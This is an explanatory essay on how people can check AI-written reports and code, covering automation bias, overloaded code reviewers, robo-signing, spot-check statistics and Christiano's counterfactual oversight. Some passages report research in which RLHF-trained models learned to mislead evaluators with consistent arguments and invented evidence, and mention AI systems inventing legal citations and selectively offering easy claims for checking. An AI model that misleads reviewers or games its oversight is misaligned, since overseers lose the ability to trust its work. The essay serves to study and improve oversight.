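A follow-up trial with doctors is somewhat encouraging. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked on six cases with a newer version of ChatGPT, and the researchers again planted errors in its recommendations for three of them. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and a traffic light for each case that combined the ratings of three other language models. They scored significantly higher than the doctors who saw only the recommendations. Because they saw both, the trial can't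 separate the effect of the test accuracy from that of the traffic light. I would be surprised if the test accuracy accounted for most of the improvement, given how little the doctors in the first trial gained from a whole course.

### How fluent text hides gaps

A person writing a report who can't find a bus's winter range may leave a blank or write a vague sentence that makes the reader suspicious. A language model can fill the same gap with a sentence that reads as smoothly as the ones around it, so the reader loses a useful sign that something is missing.

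The closest experiment on this is about whether people recognise gaps in their own knowledge. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people in five studies about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their language model nearly always got wrong, so that following its advice could not be a sensible way to save effort.

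In the first study, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while those who could ask the model declined 6 per cent. In a later study without payment for accuracy, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76. Paying ten cents for a correct answer and deducting ten for a wrong one made people consult the model less and raised their accuracy somewhat. Even with reminders of the money before every question, people with AI declined to answer only 8 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for people without it.

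The last study is the most relevant to someone reading a finished report, because the advice appeared without anyone asking for it. With no money at stake, people declined to answer 1 per cent of the questions when they saw the advice and 35 per cent when they did not. Without the advice, many of them would evidently have realised that they didn't know the answer.

Marcoccia and colleagues did not compare fluent answers with clumsy ones, so their results show how seeing an answer affects people, but not whether its style matters. Their model was also, by design, unusually bad at these questions, and stronger models often answered all but the hardest correctly.

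Training may make wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two small models of the time, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. They trained both by reinforcement learning, with rewards meant to resemble human approval. Evaluators then judged work the models had produced before and after the training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

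The training hardly changed how often the models were right, but it made evaluators accept wrong work more often. For the passages, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent with one kind of reward and from 47 to 70 per cent with another. For programs, it rose from 30 to 48 per cent. The passage questions had only two possible answers, so after the training the evaluators would have done better by tossing a coin.

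The evaluators spent at least as long on the work as before, but the wrong answers had become harder to fault. Before the training, the model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which exposed the error. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and it backed them with invented evidence that evaluators found convincing. Its programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests of their own, which faulty programs often passed.

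*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later ICLR blogpost by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on where these convincing errors came from. They went through the code and found that it had cut the passages so short that, in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases, the model could not have worked out the right answer. The second model, which scored the answers during training, did not see the passage at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was correct.

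Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the three setups with the full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes. This time accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two setups. Wen and colleagues had told them that the limited information was deliberate, because people who evaluate answers often lack the full text too.

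The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training produces misleading answers, but it does not affect the measurements of the evaluators. People who had the passage and three minutes to consult it accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues also agree that training on approval can reward a model for misleading people, and say this has happened in products trained on users' reactions. In their own corrected run, the reward model had access to the source.

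## What happens when more work arrives than can be checked?

Reviewers who receive more work than they can check have to let some of it wait, look at each piece less closely, or let some of it through unread. All three happened at a software company that asked its engineers to double their output, and the company let researchers study its records.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can comment on, approve or reject before it merges into the shared code. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer emailed several hundred engineers a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for AI coding tools and set no limit on their use.

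The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, and the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. AI accounted for only part of the increase. When He and colleagues compared developers before and after they adopted the tools, controlling for anything that affected everyone in the same month, they estimated the gain from AI at about 1.5 times.

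Across the company, the number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of changes that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
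| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Gan's model of the checked share comes close to predicting the second row. If each reviewer had kept commenting on the same number of changes, the share with a comment would have fallen from 39 per cent to 39 × 1.5/3.1, or 19 per cent. The measured share was 21 per cent. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Changes that no other person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 per cent of a total three times as large, so their number grew about ninefold.

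A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may have read it and found nothing wrong, or an automated reviewer may have already made the obvious points. But if people were still reading as carefully as before, they would probably have commented more as the changes became longer and more numerous.

Changes that did get a commented review also took longer to merge. Before the increase, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from first edit to merge. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall figure recovered sooner because more changes were merging without a commented review.

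### What a flat revert rate shows

Reverts, which undo an earlier change, usually because it broke something, fell slightly as a share of all changes. They should have become more common if thinner review had let through many more bad changes. He and colleagues also found that in the week after an AI-written change merged, its author was about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix than after other changes, and about five points more likely to open a new feature. Authors seem to have been busier in general, without spending a larger share of their time on repairs.

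This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If human comments had been stopping a large share of the serious, quickly visible faults, losing nearly half the coverage should have had a noticeable effect. The automated reviewers may have caught those faults instead, or the human reviewers may never have caught many of them, as people who want to end human review would expect.

The revert rate is a much weaker measure of residual error. Developers revert a change only after someone has noticed a fault, traced it to that change and decided to undo the change rather than repair it. They may choose repair more often now that AI makes it easy. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all changes, and He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. A security hole or a design that is hard to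 maintain may also not cause trouble until after the study ends. And even at a flat revert rate, failures increase with the number of changes. If developers revert 1 per cent of changes, there are 100 failures in 10,000 changes and 310 in 31,000.

Reports don't even have a revert rate, the share of changes that are later undone. A program with a serious bug may crash within a day, but a town that relies on a report with the wrong winter range for its electric buses won't find out until January, and may then blame the buses rather than the report.

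### Are other reviewers doing the same?

Evidence from public software projects is mixed. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 28 per cent in the first tenth of their reviews to 42 per cent in the last tenth, and they wrote 22 per cent fewer comments per review. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. Yu and colleagues suspect habit, but they had no measure of whether the agents' code had improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

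*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found what looks like the opposite trend. The share of merged agent-written changes that had no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 14 per cent by early 2026, the same as for human-written changes. Both findings can be true, since a project can review more of its changes while looking at each one less closely.

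Agarwal and colleagues found that in 40 per cent of cases, the only person who examined an agent's change was the developer who had started the agent. Agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. The same question of definition arises when someone asks an assistant for a report and then approves it. They didn't write the report, but they chose the question and probably want the answer to be usable.

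### Sending the work back to the author

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them with heavy review loads, and collected 2,590 survey responses in July and August 2026. One interviewee said of code authors: "People are in a rush—they want an approval, they don't want a review". Of the survey respondents who could compare, 47 per cent said they now more often gave a less thorough review than they wanted to, while 19 per cent said they did so less often. Keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder for 56 per cent and easier for 22 per cent.

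Nearly half of the respondents said that authors were now more often unable to explain a change they had submitted, twice as many as said this happened less often. Reviewers could once go easier on a colleague with a good record, but one interviewee now checks every change as closely as he would an intern's, because he can't tell how much of it the colleague wrote or read. However, more respondents said that missing context in descriptions had become rarer than said it had become more common.

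Most people who used AI to help them review said it made their reviews faster and better. But they found it no easier to keep up than people who did not use it, and if anything slightly harder. This is probably because overloaded people are more likely to turn to AI for help, but the result doesn't suggest that the tools solved the overload.

The most popular remedy was to expect authors to review their own work before asking anyone else to. Of the respondents who ranked remedies, 27 per cent put it among the two most helpful, and nearly as many chose asking authors to explain the purpose of a change. One engineering manager asks his team to run an AI reviewer on each change before submitting it, then runs the same reviewer himself to check whether they did. Newman and colleagues report opinions about what helps and did not test whether any of these remedies reduces errors.

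When work is sent back, someone still has to check it, but that job now falls to the person who decides how much to produce. An author who has to read every change before submitting it can't submit fifty a day. Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, describe offices that produce reports without such a rule. Someone with no expertise in a subject can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes and send it to an expert for a "sanity check" that takes hours. The experts they describe sometimes cope by letting a report through. By their estimate, creators used to do about 80 per cent of the work and reviewers 20, and the proportions have now reversed. That estimate is impressionistic and comes from an opinion piece that draws on a panel discussion.

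### What a signature means once the reading has stopped

People signed documents without reading them long before language models existed. To foreclose on a home through the courts, a US lender files an affidavit, a sworn statement by someone who claims personal knowledge of the facts. By mid-2010 about 2.5 million home loans were in foreclosure, more than four times the historical rate, according to testimony published by the House Financial Services Committee.

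Jeffrey Stephan, who led a document team at the lender GMAC, testified in June 2010 that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 foreclosure documents a month, and possibly 10,000. At 10,000 a month, a full-time worker has about a minute for each document. ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal* reports that neither he nor his team verified the information. Other companies did much the same, and the practice became known as robo-signing. According to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *November Oversight Report* (2010), the companies under suspicion handled $6.4 trillion in mortgages.

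Beth Ann Cottrell, who signed for the bank Chase, testified that she had no personal knowledge of the facts but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". Hardwig would accept such a chain of trust if someone at the end of it had looked at the loan. In Stephan's case, nobody on the team had. Many of the borrowers may have been behind on their payments, but the courts had asked for evidence that someone knew this, and the signature no longer provided any. The ABA Journal's *Ally Employee’s Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges* reported that Stephan's employer halted evictions in 23 states after he admitted that he had not read the paperwork.

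In the second case, software makes a recommendation. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 payment claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A program called PxDx compared the treatment on each claim with a list of diagnoses, and doctors could reject the mismatches in batches without opening a patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said that rejecting 50 took ten seconds, according to *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* (Becker's Payer Issues).

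Cigna disputes this account (Becker's Payer Issues, *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*). It says the system pays routine claims quickly and leaves its doctors more time for complicated ones. That is a reasonable way to use limited review time if the program is accurate, and a company could say so openly. It is harder to defend if the law or the patient's contract promises that a doctor will look at each case, as members who sued Cigna in California say it does. Cigna's doctors also had little time for some of the requests they did consider. A later investigation, reposted by PNHP, found an internal target of four minutes for approving an expensive treatment in advance, and a former Cigna doctor recalled colleagues telling her they couldn't do the job well in that time.

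In courts, the unread text now often comes from a language model. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of cases in which someone relied on material that an AI system made up, usually citations of judgments that don't exist. It held more than 1,000 cases by spring 2026. Many of the filings came from people without a lawyer, and the database misses inventions that nobody noticed, so it can't show how common the problem is.

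Judges have not accepted the use of AI as an excuse for unchecked work. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, in February 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for filing a brief drafted with AI without verifying it. A few months earlier, in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal court had said that the responsible lawyer must personally read and verify every citation, whatever its source. This is demanding but feasible, since checking thirty citations at three minutes each takes an hour and a half. However, a lawyer who obeys the rule can file only as much as they have time to check.

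Academic reviewers, who have no such duty, also let invented references through. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at two leading computer-science conferences contained at least two references that an AI had probably made up.

### What the law asks of a human overseer

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants or lenders use to judge borrowers. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot when it is going wrong, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence,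 training and authority. Lawmakers have postponed these duties to December 2027 for most such uses.

The Act sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee in a day, whereas the US rule on cell samples does set a daily limit. Naito points out that Article 14 assumes reviewers have the capacity to examine what they approve.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Under guidance that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company cannot avoid the restriction just by having an employee click "approve". Human involvement must be meaningful, which means the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An employee who spends 1.2 seconds on a case and never opens the file would clearly fail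 that test. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily, even though an employee of the lender formally decides.

Neither law helps the person with twenty reports much, because a report on buses is not a decision about an individual and falls outside the high-risk categories. Whoever signs it will mostly answer to an employer, a client or a professional body.

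### Limit the work, review all of it, or stop reviewing

People who agree that reviewers are overloaded disagree about the remedy, and some want less work to arrive. The programmer Ronacher (2026), in *The Final Bottleneck*, compares a growing backlog to a bathtub that overflows however large it is. One project he mentions had more than 2,500 changes waiting. Another automatically closes changes from people its maintainers do not already trust. Ronacher argues that machines can't be responsible for the result, so the person who is responsible has to understand it, and work can go no faster than that person.

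Naito argues that if the load on reviewers grows by a percentage every year while capacity stays level or grows by a fixed amount, the load eventually exceeds capacity. Suppose an organisation now uses half its review capacity and its load grows by 30 per cent a year. Without new reviewers, it runs out of capacity after ln 2/ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. A one-time doubling of the number of reviewers would add another 2.6 years. Halving the growth rate to 15 per cent from the start would make the original capacity last about five years.

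Naito proposes scoring submissions by things anyone can count, such as pages, claims and references, and capping the total score that reviewers admit in a period. Anything beyond the cap can wait. Applying the cap doesn't require judging quality, which would use up the time the cap is meant to protect. But good work waits along with bad, and people with money may find ways around the delay. In Naito's simulation, under assumed growth rates, the scheme gains a median of three years over adding capacity alone. The argument also assumes that the load keeps compounding, but people may stop producing reports once they learn that nobody reads them.

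The scheme is meant for places that have to accept submissions from anyone, such as patent offices and journals. The preprint server arXiv has already limited each person to two submissions a month. An office that orders its own reports has the easier option of ordering fewer. The person with twenty reports could ask for thirteen and check five claims in each, or ask for two and check everything. The office loses whatever the missing reports would have been worth, which may not be much if nobody was going to read them properly.

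A second camp wants a person to review everything. Newman and colleagues note that the security organisation OWASP and the Debian software project both require this for code, citing security and responsibility. Another reason is to keep understanding the work. One of their interviewees said he didn't want to hand reviewing to an agent because it was his main way of knowing what was happening in the product. An organisation that stops reading its own work may have no one left who can tell when the automatic checks are wrong. But requiring review doesn't limit how much work arrives. If the volume keeps growing, the organisation has to either slow down so reviewers can read it all, as the first camp proposes, or accept approvals like Stephan's.

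The third camp would stop requiring human review of code. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that people were never especially good at it. He cites research at Microsoft which found that reviewers rarely catch deep logic errors and mostly improve style and share knowledge. Developers at large companies spend 10 to 15 per cent of their hours on review, and changes often wait more than a day. In his view, requiring people to review what agents write "provides no genuine assurance", because reviewers approve code that looks right and passes the tests. He would have tests, security scans and an independent AI reviewer decide on routine changes, and keep human review for high-risk changes, new designs and code for which a named person is legally responsible. The company StrongDM goes further and tells its agents that humans must not review code at all.

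His criticism of nominal review is hard to rebut, and the flat revert rate at He and colleagues' company is at least consistent with it. His case for what should replace it is less convincing. The paper reports no new experiment, and he concedes that a reviewer from the same family of models as the author may share its blind spots. Tests also cover only what someone thought to test. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees described an AI-written fix that solved its problem but would have broken the way nearly everyone views their mail. The team realised this only after the change had gone in, so their human review had missed it too.

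That example suggests the choice should depend on what happens after a mistake. A team that can detect a broken mail program within hours and restore the old version has good reason to spend less time reading routine changes. Monperrus would extend his rule to research papers, using automated verification for automated papers, but decisions based on a paper or a report, such as a town's purchase of sixty buses, are often harder to undo.

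## What can a spot check show?

In a spot check, the reviewer checks part of the work and uses the result to judge the rest. If the person with twenty reports picks 100 of the 800 claims at random and all 100 are right, most of the other 700 are probably right too. Statisticians have a short formula for how many could still be wrong.

### The rule of three

Suppose a share p of the claims is false. A claim picked at random is then right with probability 1 − p, and n such claims are all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean sample becomes. To find the largest p that would still produce a clean sample one time in twenty, solve

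(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If n random checks find no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. This is called the rule of three. For 100 clean checks, the limit is 3 per cent. The limit is the error rate p at which n checks would have a 5 per cent chance of finding no errors, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so taking logarithms of both sides gives −np ≈ −3, or p ≈ 3/n.

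Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explained the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. They looked at published series of appendix and gallbladder operations, none of which had reported a blood vessel injury that led to the loss of a limb or death. The rule still allowed a true risk as high as 4 in 1,000 for the largest series and 12 in 100 for the smallest. The approximation is meant for samples of more than 30, but it is still close at 20, where it gives 15 per cent and the exact answer is 14. At five it is too inaccurate to use, giving 60 per cent when the exact answer is 45.

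The 95 per cent describes how reliable the method is. If the error rate is above the limit, a sample will come back clean less than one time in twenty. The chance that today's reports are below the limit also depends on how good they were likely to be before anyone looked, so it isn't necessarily 95 per cent.

The upper limit isn't a best guess either. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a cautious limit can backfire when used in a later calculation, and recommends combining the sample with whatever else is known. Suppose 5 of 100 earlier claims from the same assistant were false, and today's reports are the same kind of work. Pooling those claims with today's 100 error-free ones gives 5 in 200, or 17 or 18 false claims among the 700 unchecked ones. Someone with no prior knowledge who considered every error rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely would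 expect about seven.

### Five claims from each report

The person can sample 100 claims by picking five at random from each of the twenty reports. At three minutes a claim, this takes five of the six hours, which leaves too little time to read most of the reports in full.

Three per cent of 800 is 24, but the exact limit is slightly lower because the person has already checked an eighth of the claims. Each false claim has a 7 in 8 chance of being left out of the sample. If there are 22 false claims, the chance that the sample misses all of them is about (7/8)²², or 5.3 per cent. With 23, it falls below 5 per cent. So after 100 clean checks, there may still be up to 22 false claims among the 700 unchecked ones.

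This assumes that the person recognises every false claim they examine. If they recognise only 70 per cent, the chance of picking a given false claim and recognising it falls from 12.5 to 8.75 per cent, and the limit rises to about 32 false claims. As a rough rule, the limit on the error rate becomes 3/(nd), where d is the detection rate. When a medical study reports no harm from a treatment, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

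If the person reads all twenty reports first, they have time for only 36 checks. Even if all 36 claims are right and the person would have recognised any error, as many as 62 of the 800 claims could be false.

A sample that contains errors is often more useful than a clean one. If four of the 100 claims are false, the best estimate for the whole day is 32 false claims, though the sample is compatible with an error rate of anywhere from about 1 to 10 per cent. The person can correct only the four errors they found, but they now have good grounds for sending the reports back.

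### One fatal error

One false claim can ruin a report even if the error rate is low. Suppose the bus report's only false claim is the winter range, and the whole recommendation depends on it. A random check of five of the 40 claims has a 12.5 per cent chance of including it. The person would need to check 20 claims for an even chance of finding it and 38 for a 95 per cent chance.

If every one of the twenty reports had one such error, the sample of 100 would include at least one of these false claims 93 per cent of the time. On average it would include two or three, leaving seventeen or eighteen reports with an undetected fatal error. The sample can therefore be good evidence about the assistant but poor evidence about any one report. Even if a report passes all five of its checks, the 95 per cent upper limit is 17 false claims out of forty.

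The person could instead spend the day checking every claim in three reports chosen at random. That takes 120 checks rather than 100. If two of the twenty reports are bad, the chance that the three include at least one of them is

1 − (18/20 × 17/19 × 16/18) = 0.28

or 28 per cent. The alternative of checking five claims in every report does better or worse depending on how bad the bad reports are.

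| False claims in each of the two bad reports | Chance of finding any by checking five claims in every report | Chance of finding any by checking three reports fully |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 28% |
| 2 | 42% | 28% |
| 5 | 76% | 28% |
| 10 | 95% | 28% |

Spreading the checks across reports works better than checking whole reports, unless each bad report has just one false claim. Checking three whole reports lets the person correct those three completely, but they learn little about the others. The 120 claims they check come from only three reports, and if an assistant misreads a source, several claims in the same report may be wrong. If all three reports are entirely correct, up to eleven of the remaining seventeen could contain errors, at the same 95 per cent level.

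The two methods also work well together. After making five checks in every report, the person has an hour left, which is enough time for twenty more checks in whichever report failed one.

### Who chooses the sample, and when

These figures hold only if the claims are chosen at random. People who pick claims by eye will probably favour those that have a link beside them or look quick to check. Numbering the claims and using a random number generator is safer. Choosing claims by importance may be a better use of the time, but the rule of three doesn't apply to a sample chosen that way.

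The reviewer should choose which claims to check only after the work is finished. If the person running the assistant knows that the reviewer always checks the first five claims, they can correct those five and leave the other 35 as they are.

The assistant shouldn't choose which claims to check either. If the reviewer asks it for five claims to verify, it may offer the five with the best sources, even without intending to mislead. It also shouldn't draw up the list of claims to sample from, because a claim missing from the list can't be selected. Picking random sentences from the report itself avoids this problem.

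A spot check can miss invented references if the reviewer drops claims that are hard to check. Mocan and colleagues' program could get the full text of only 58 per cent of the references it looked for. Suppose a reviewer draws 100 claims, finds the sources for 58, confirms all 58 and drops the rest. The upper limit on the error rate is then about 5 per cent, but it applies only to claims whose sources the reviewer can obtain. Invented sources can't be obtained, so any claims that cite them would be among the 42 dropped. The reviewer should record those 42 as unverified and not replace them with easier ones.

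### Estimating what the reviewer missed

The limit of 32 false claims depended on a detection rate of 70 per cent, which in practice the person would have to measure. One way is for a colleague to plant errors in ten claims before the review, keep a list of them, and restore the originals afterwards. Suppose the reviewer finds six of the ten planted errors and twelve real ones. Their detection rate is then about 60 per cent, so there were probably about 12/0.6 = 20 real errors, of which about eight remain.

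Planting errors requires only one reviewer, but ten planted errors give only a rough estimate. A reviewer who finds six of the ten could have a true detection rate between about 26 and 88 per cent, which would put the number of real errors between 14 and 46. The planted errors must also be about as hard to notice as the real ones. Changing 20 per cent to 200 per cent, for example, creates an error that is much easier to notice than the original mistake. Someone must also remove every planted error after the test.

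Another way is to have two people review the same work independently and compare their lists. Suppose one finds twelve errors, the other finds ten, and six appear on both lists. The second reviewer found six of the first reviewer's twelve, which suggests that the second reviewer notices about half of all errors. If ten is half, there are twenty in all. The general formula is

total errors ≈ (found by A × found by B) / found by both

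or here 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the reviewers have found sixteen different errors, so about four remain.

Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* traces its use on software faults to 1992. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, describe how a team can use the estimate to decide whether a document needs another inspection.

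With two reviewers, the estimate is likely to be too low. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* tested several versions of the method on real software inspection data and found that they tended to underestimate the number of defects, especially with fewer than four inspectors. No version met the paper's standard for accuracy with fewer than four.

Some errors are harder to find than others, but the formula assumes they are all equally easy. A report might have thirty errors, ten obvious and twenty subtle. Both reviewers find all ten obvious ones, and each also finds two subtle ones that the other misses. They have twelve errors each and ten in common, so the formula gives 144/10, or about fourteen. Since they have found fourteen between them, they would conclude that none are left, when sixteen remain. Reviewers who talk to each other during the review also lower the estimate,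 because they end up with more errors in common. If they divide the work, with one checking the figures and the other the law, they will have few errors in common and the estimate will be too high.

Both methods are therefore most useful for showing that errors remain. If two reviewers find mostly different errors in the same report, many more probably remain. If they find the same errors, they may have found everything, or they may both be good at finding one kind of error and have missed others.

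### How occasional review can shape a model

Besides measuring the work, a spot check can change it if the results go into training the model. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, a post on the explanatory website Arbital, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposes a way for one person to oversee a very large number of machine decisions. He explains in a project summary, reproduced in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016), that this would be useful because having a person control every decision becomes more limiting and more expensive as AI becomes more capable.

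Each time the system needs a person's judgement, it has perhaps a 0.001 per cent chance of consulting them. The person can take hours over the answer and may give it long after the system has acted. Whether or not it consults them, the system predicts what they would say if consulted and acts on that prediction, so the person is in the loop only counterfactually. At 800 claims a day, the person with twenty reports would receive about one claim every four months.

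In a second post, *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano compares this with ordinary training. A developer normally trains a model on collected examples and then releases it, and the model may face situations the examples didn't cover. Under counterfactual oversight, the training examples are selected at random from the model's real work, only after it has made its decisions. If the model can't predict which decisions a person will review, it can't treat them differently, so good behaviour on the reviewed decisions should carry over to the rest. Random selection that the model can't predict is also what makes a spot check a valid measurement.

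This kind of review affects a model differently from the way audits affect an employee. A contractor who gets paid for twenty reports, and knows that the client will check one, profits from cutting corners on the other nineteen. A model that learns only from reviewed reports gains nothing from the unreviewed ones, because they don't change it. Reviewing fewer reports slows the learning but doesn't make carelessness pay. (Commercial assistants also learn from other sources, and a customer's spot checks may never reach the developer.)

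Christiano gives two reasons not to reduce the reviews to zero: the person would forget how to do the job, and the system would have too little evidence of how the person judges. He thinks a system that understands people well could manage with few direct examples, just as someone who has heard a person say "please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the person would object to a plan that involves dropping them. A weaker system would need regular reviews, though many similar machines could share the results.

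A spot check is still limited by what the reviewer can catch. Christiano says that if the system predicts people very well, any failure will be either a wrong prediction or a mistake that would also have happened under human oversight. The second kind is common in review of AI-written work, because reviewers miss many errors and training rewards the false claims they accept. A model that predicts the reviewer perfectly will also predict which false claims will pass, however often its work is selected for review.

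Reviewing less often leaves time to review better. A person who has to judge one report a day can look up every source, redo the reasoning and ask a specialist. Christiano counts this as a main advantage of the method, and suggests that a prediction of a careful person's verdict could be better than a hurried person's actual verdict. To test this, he proposes recording the circumstances of some decisions, letting people think about them at length, and seeing whether a machine or a person under time pressure comes closer to the considered answer. But more thorough review means fewer checks, and 100 quick checks usually give a better estimate of an error rate than three very thorough ones. Thoroughness matters more when the verdicts are used for training, because a wrong verdict teaches the wrong lesson.

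Christiano limits a related argument to what he calls low-stakes decisions. In *Low stakes alignment*, he considers a system that developers keep retraining on the decisions it actually faces. It may do badly for a while when conditions change, but it will adapt. His target is a total loss, compared with a system that does what people want, that grows no faster than

ρ · k · √T

where T is the number of decisions, ρ is the most that any one decision can cost, and k is how many decisions the system makes before retraining takes effect. A hundred times as many decisions would then lead to only ten times the loss, so the average loss per decision would fall to a tenth. Christiano can't prove such a bound for neural networks, the type of program that language models are, but expects something similar to hold.

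The argument works only if no small group of decisions matters much. Formatting a thousand routine summaries probably qualifies. Buying sixty buses doesn't, because the town will have spent the money before anyone can retrain the model. Christiano warns that even a long series of small decisions can go badly if things get worse in many tiny steps that people can't understand. Reviewers who don't recognise the decline can't correct it by retraining the model.

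### A format that makes errors easy to find

A spot check is bad at finding a single false claim because the rest of the report can be sound. Spot checks of mathematical proofs normally have the same weakness. In *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs*, the computer scientist Madhu Sudan points out that a "proof" of a false statement can have only one well-hidden error, like the familiar proofs that 1 = 2. A reader who checks a few random lines will almost certainly miss it.

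Sudan shows this with a standard way of writing proofs as a string of bits (0s and 1s), with a long list of conditions that each involve three bits. The proof is valid if it satisfies every condition. A false proof may fail only one of the n conditions, so a reader who tests one condition may have only a 1 in n chance of finding the failure. Similarly, a reader who checks one of the forty claims in the bus report has a 1 in 40 chance of finding the false one.

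In the early 1990s, computer scientists found a way to rewrite any such proof so that this chance doesn't shrink as the proof gets longer. *Proof Verification and the Hardness of Approximation Problems*, by Arora, Lund and colleagues, showed that a reader who checks a fixed number of randomly chosen bits will reject any supposed proof of a false statement at least half the time, and will never reject a correct proof in the right format. Repeating the test ten times leaves less than one chance in a thousand of being fooled. According to Arora's *How NP Got a New Definition*, checking about 300 bits reduces the chance to 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, even if the original proof runs to thousands of pages. Johan Håstad later reduced the test to three bits, and it still finds an error almost half the time.

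A simplified case shows how combining conditions can make a single error easier to catch. Suppose a proof has forty bits and must satisfy forty conditions, each of which says that the sum of certain bits is odd or that it is even. The reader tosses a coin for each condition and adds together those that come up heads, which produces one combined condition of the same kind. If all forty conditions hold, the combined condition holds too. If exactly one fails, the combined condition fails whenever the coin for that one came up heads. The reader therefore has a 1 in 2 chance of noticing the error, compared with 1 in 40 when checking a single condition at random.

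Testing the combined condition would normally mean reading many of the bits. The new format instead requires the author to supply a table that lists, for every possible set of bits, whether their sum is odd or even, so the reader needs only one entry. A dishonest author could fill in the table with whatever answers would pass, so the reader also tests whether the entries agree with each other, since the entries for any two sets determine what a third must be. According to Arora, if a table differs from every honest table in a share δ of its entries, it fails a random test of this kind with probability at least δ/2.

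For forty bits the table has more than a trillion entries, and conditions in real proofs are more complicated than odd and even. The actual constructions are cleverer and much more compact. Sudan estimates that one earlier version could have turned a proof of length n into one of length n to the power of a million, while the best version by 2009 lengthened it only by a factor that grows very slowly with n.

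A report in ordinary prose doesn't have this structure. The assistant can change the winter range loss from 35 to 20 per cent without changing any of the other 39 claims. Repeating the claim throughout the report wouldn't help because, as Arora notes about copying a faulty line, a dishonest author could hand over a text without the copies. The mathematical format works because the reader's test detects any text offered in support of a false statement, whether or not its author followed the rules.

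The format also requires a proof in a formal system, where every step follows from stated axioms by fixed rules. Mathematicians can write their arguments this way, with effort. But no set of axioms implies how far a particular bus will travel in January, so even a flawless formal proof would depend on an outside figure that someone would still have to look up.

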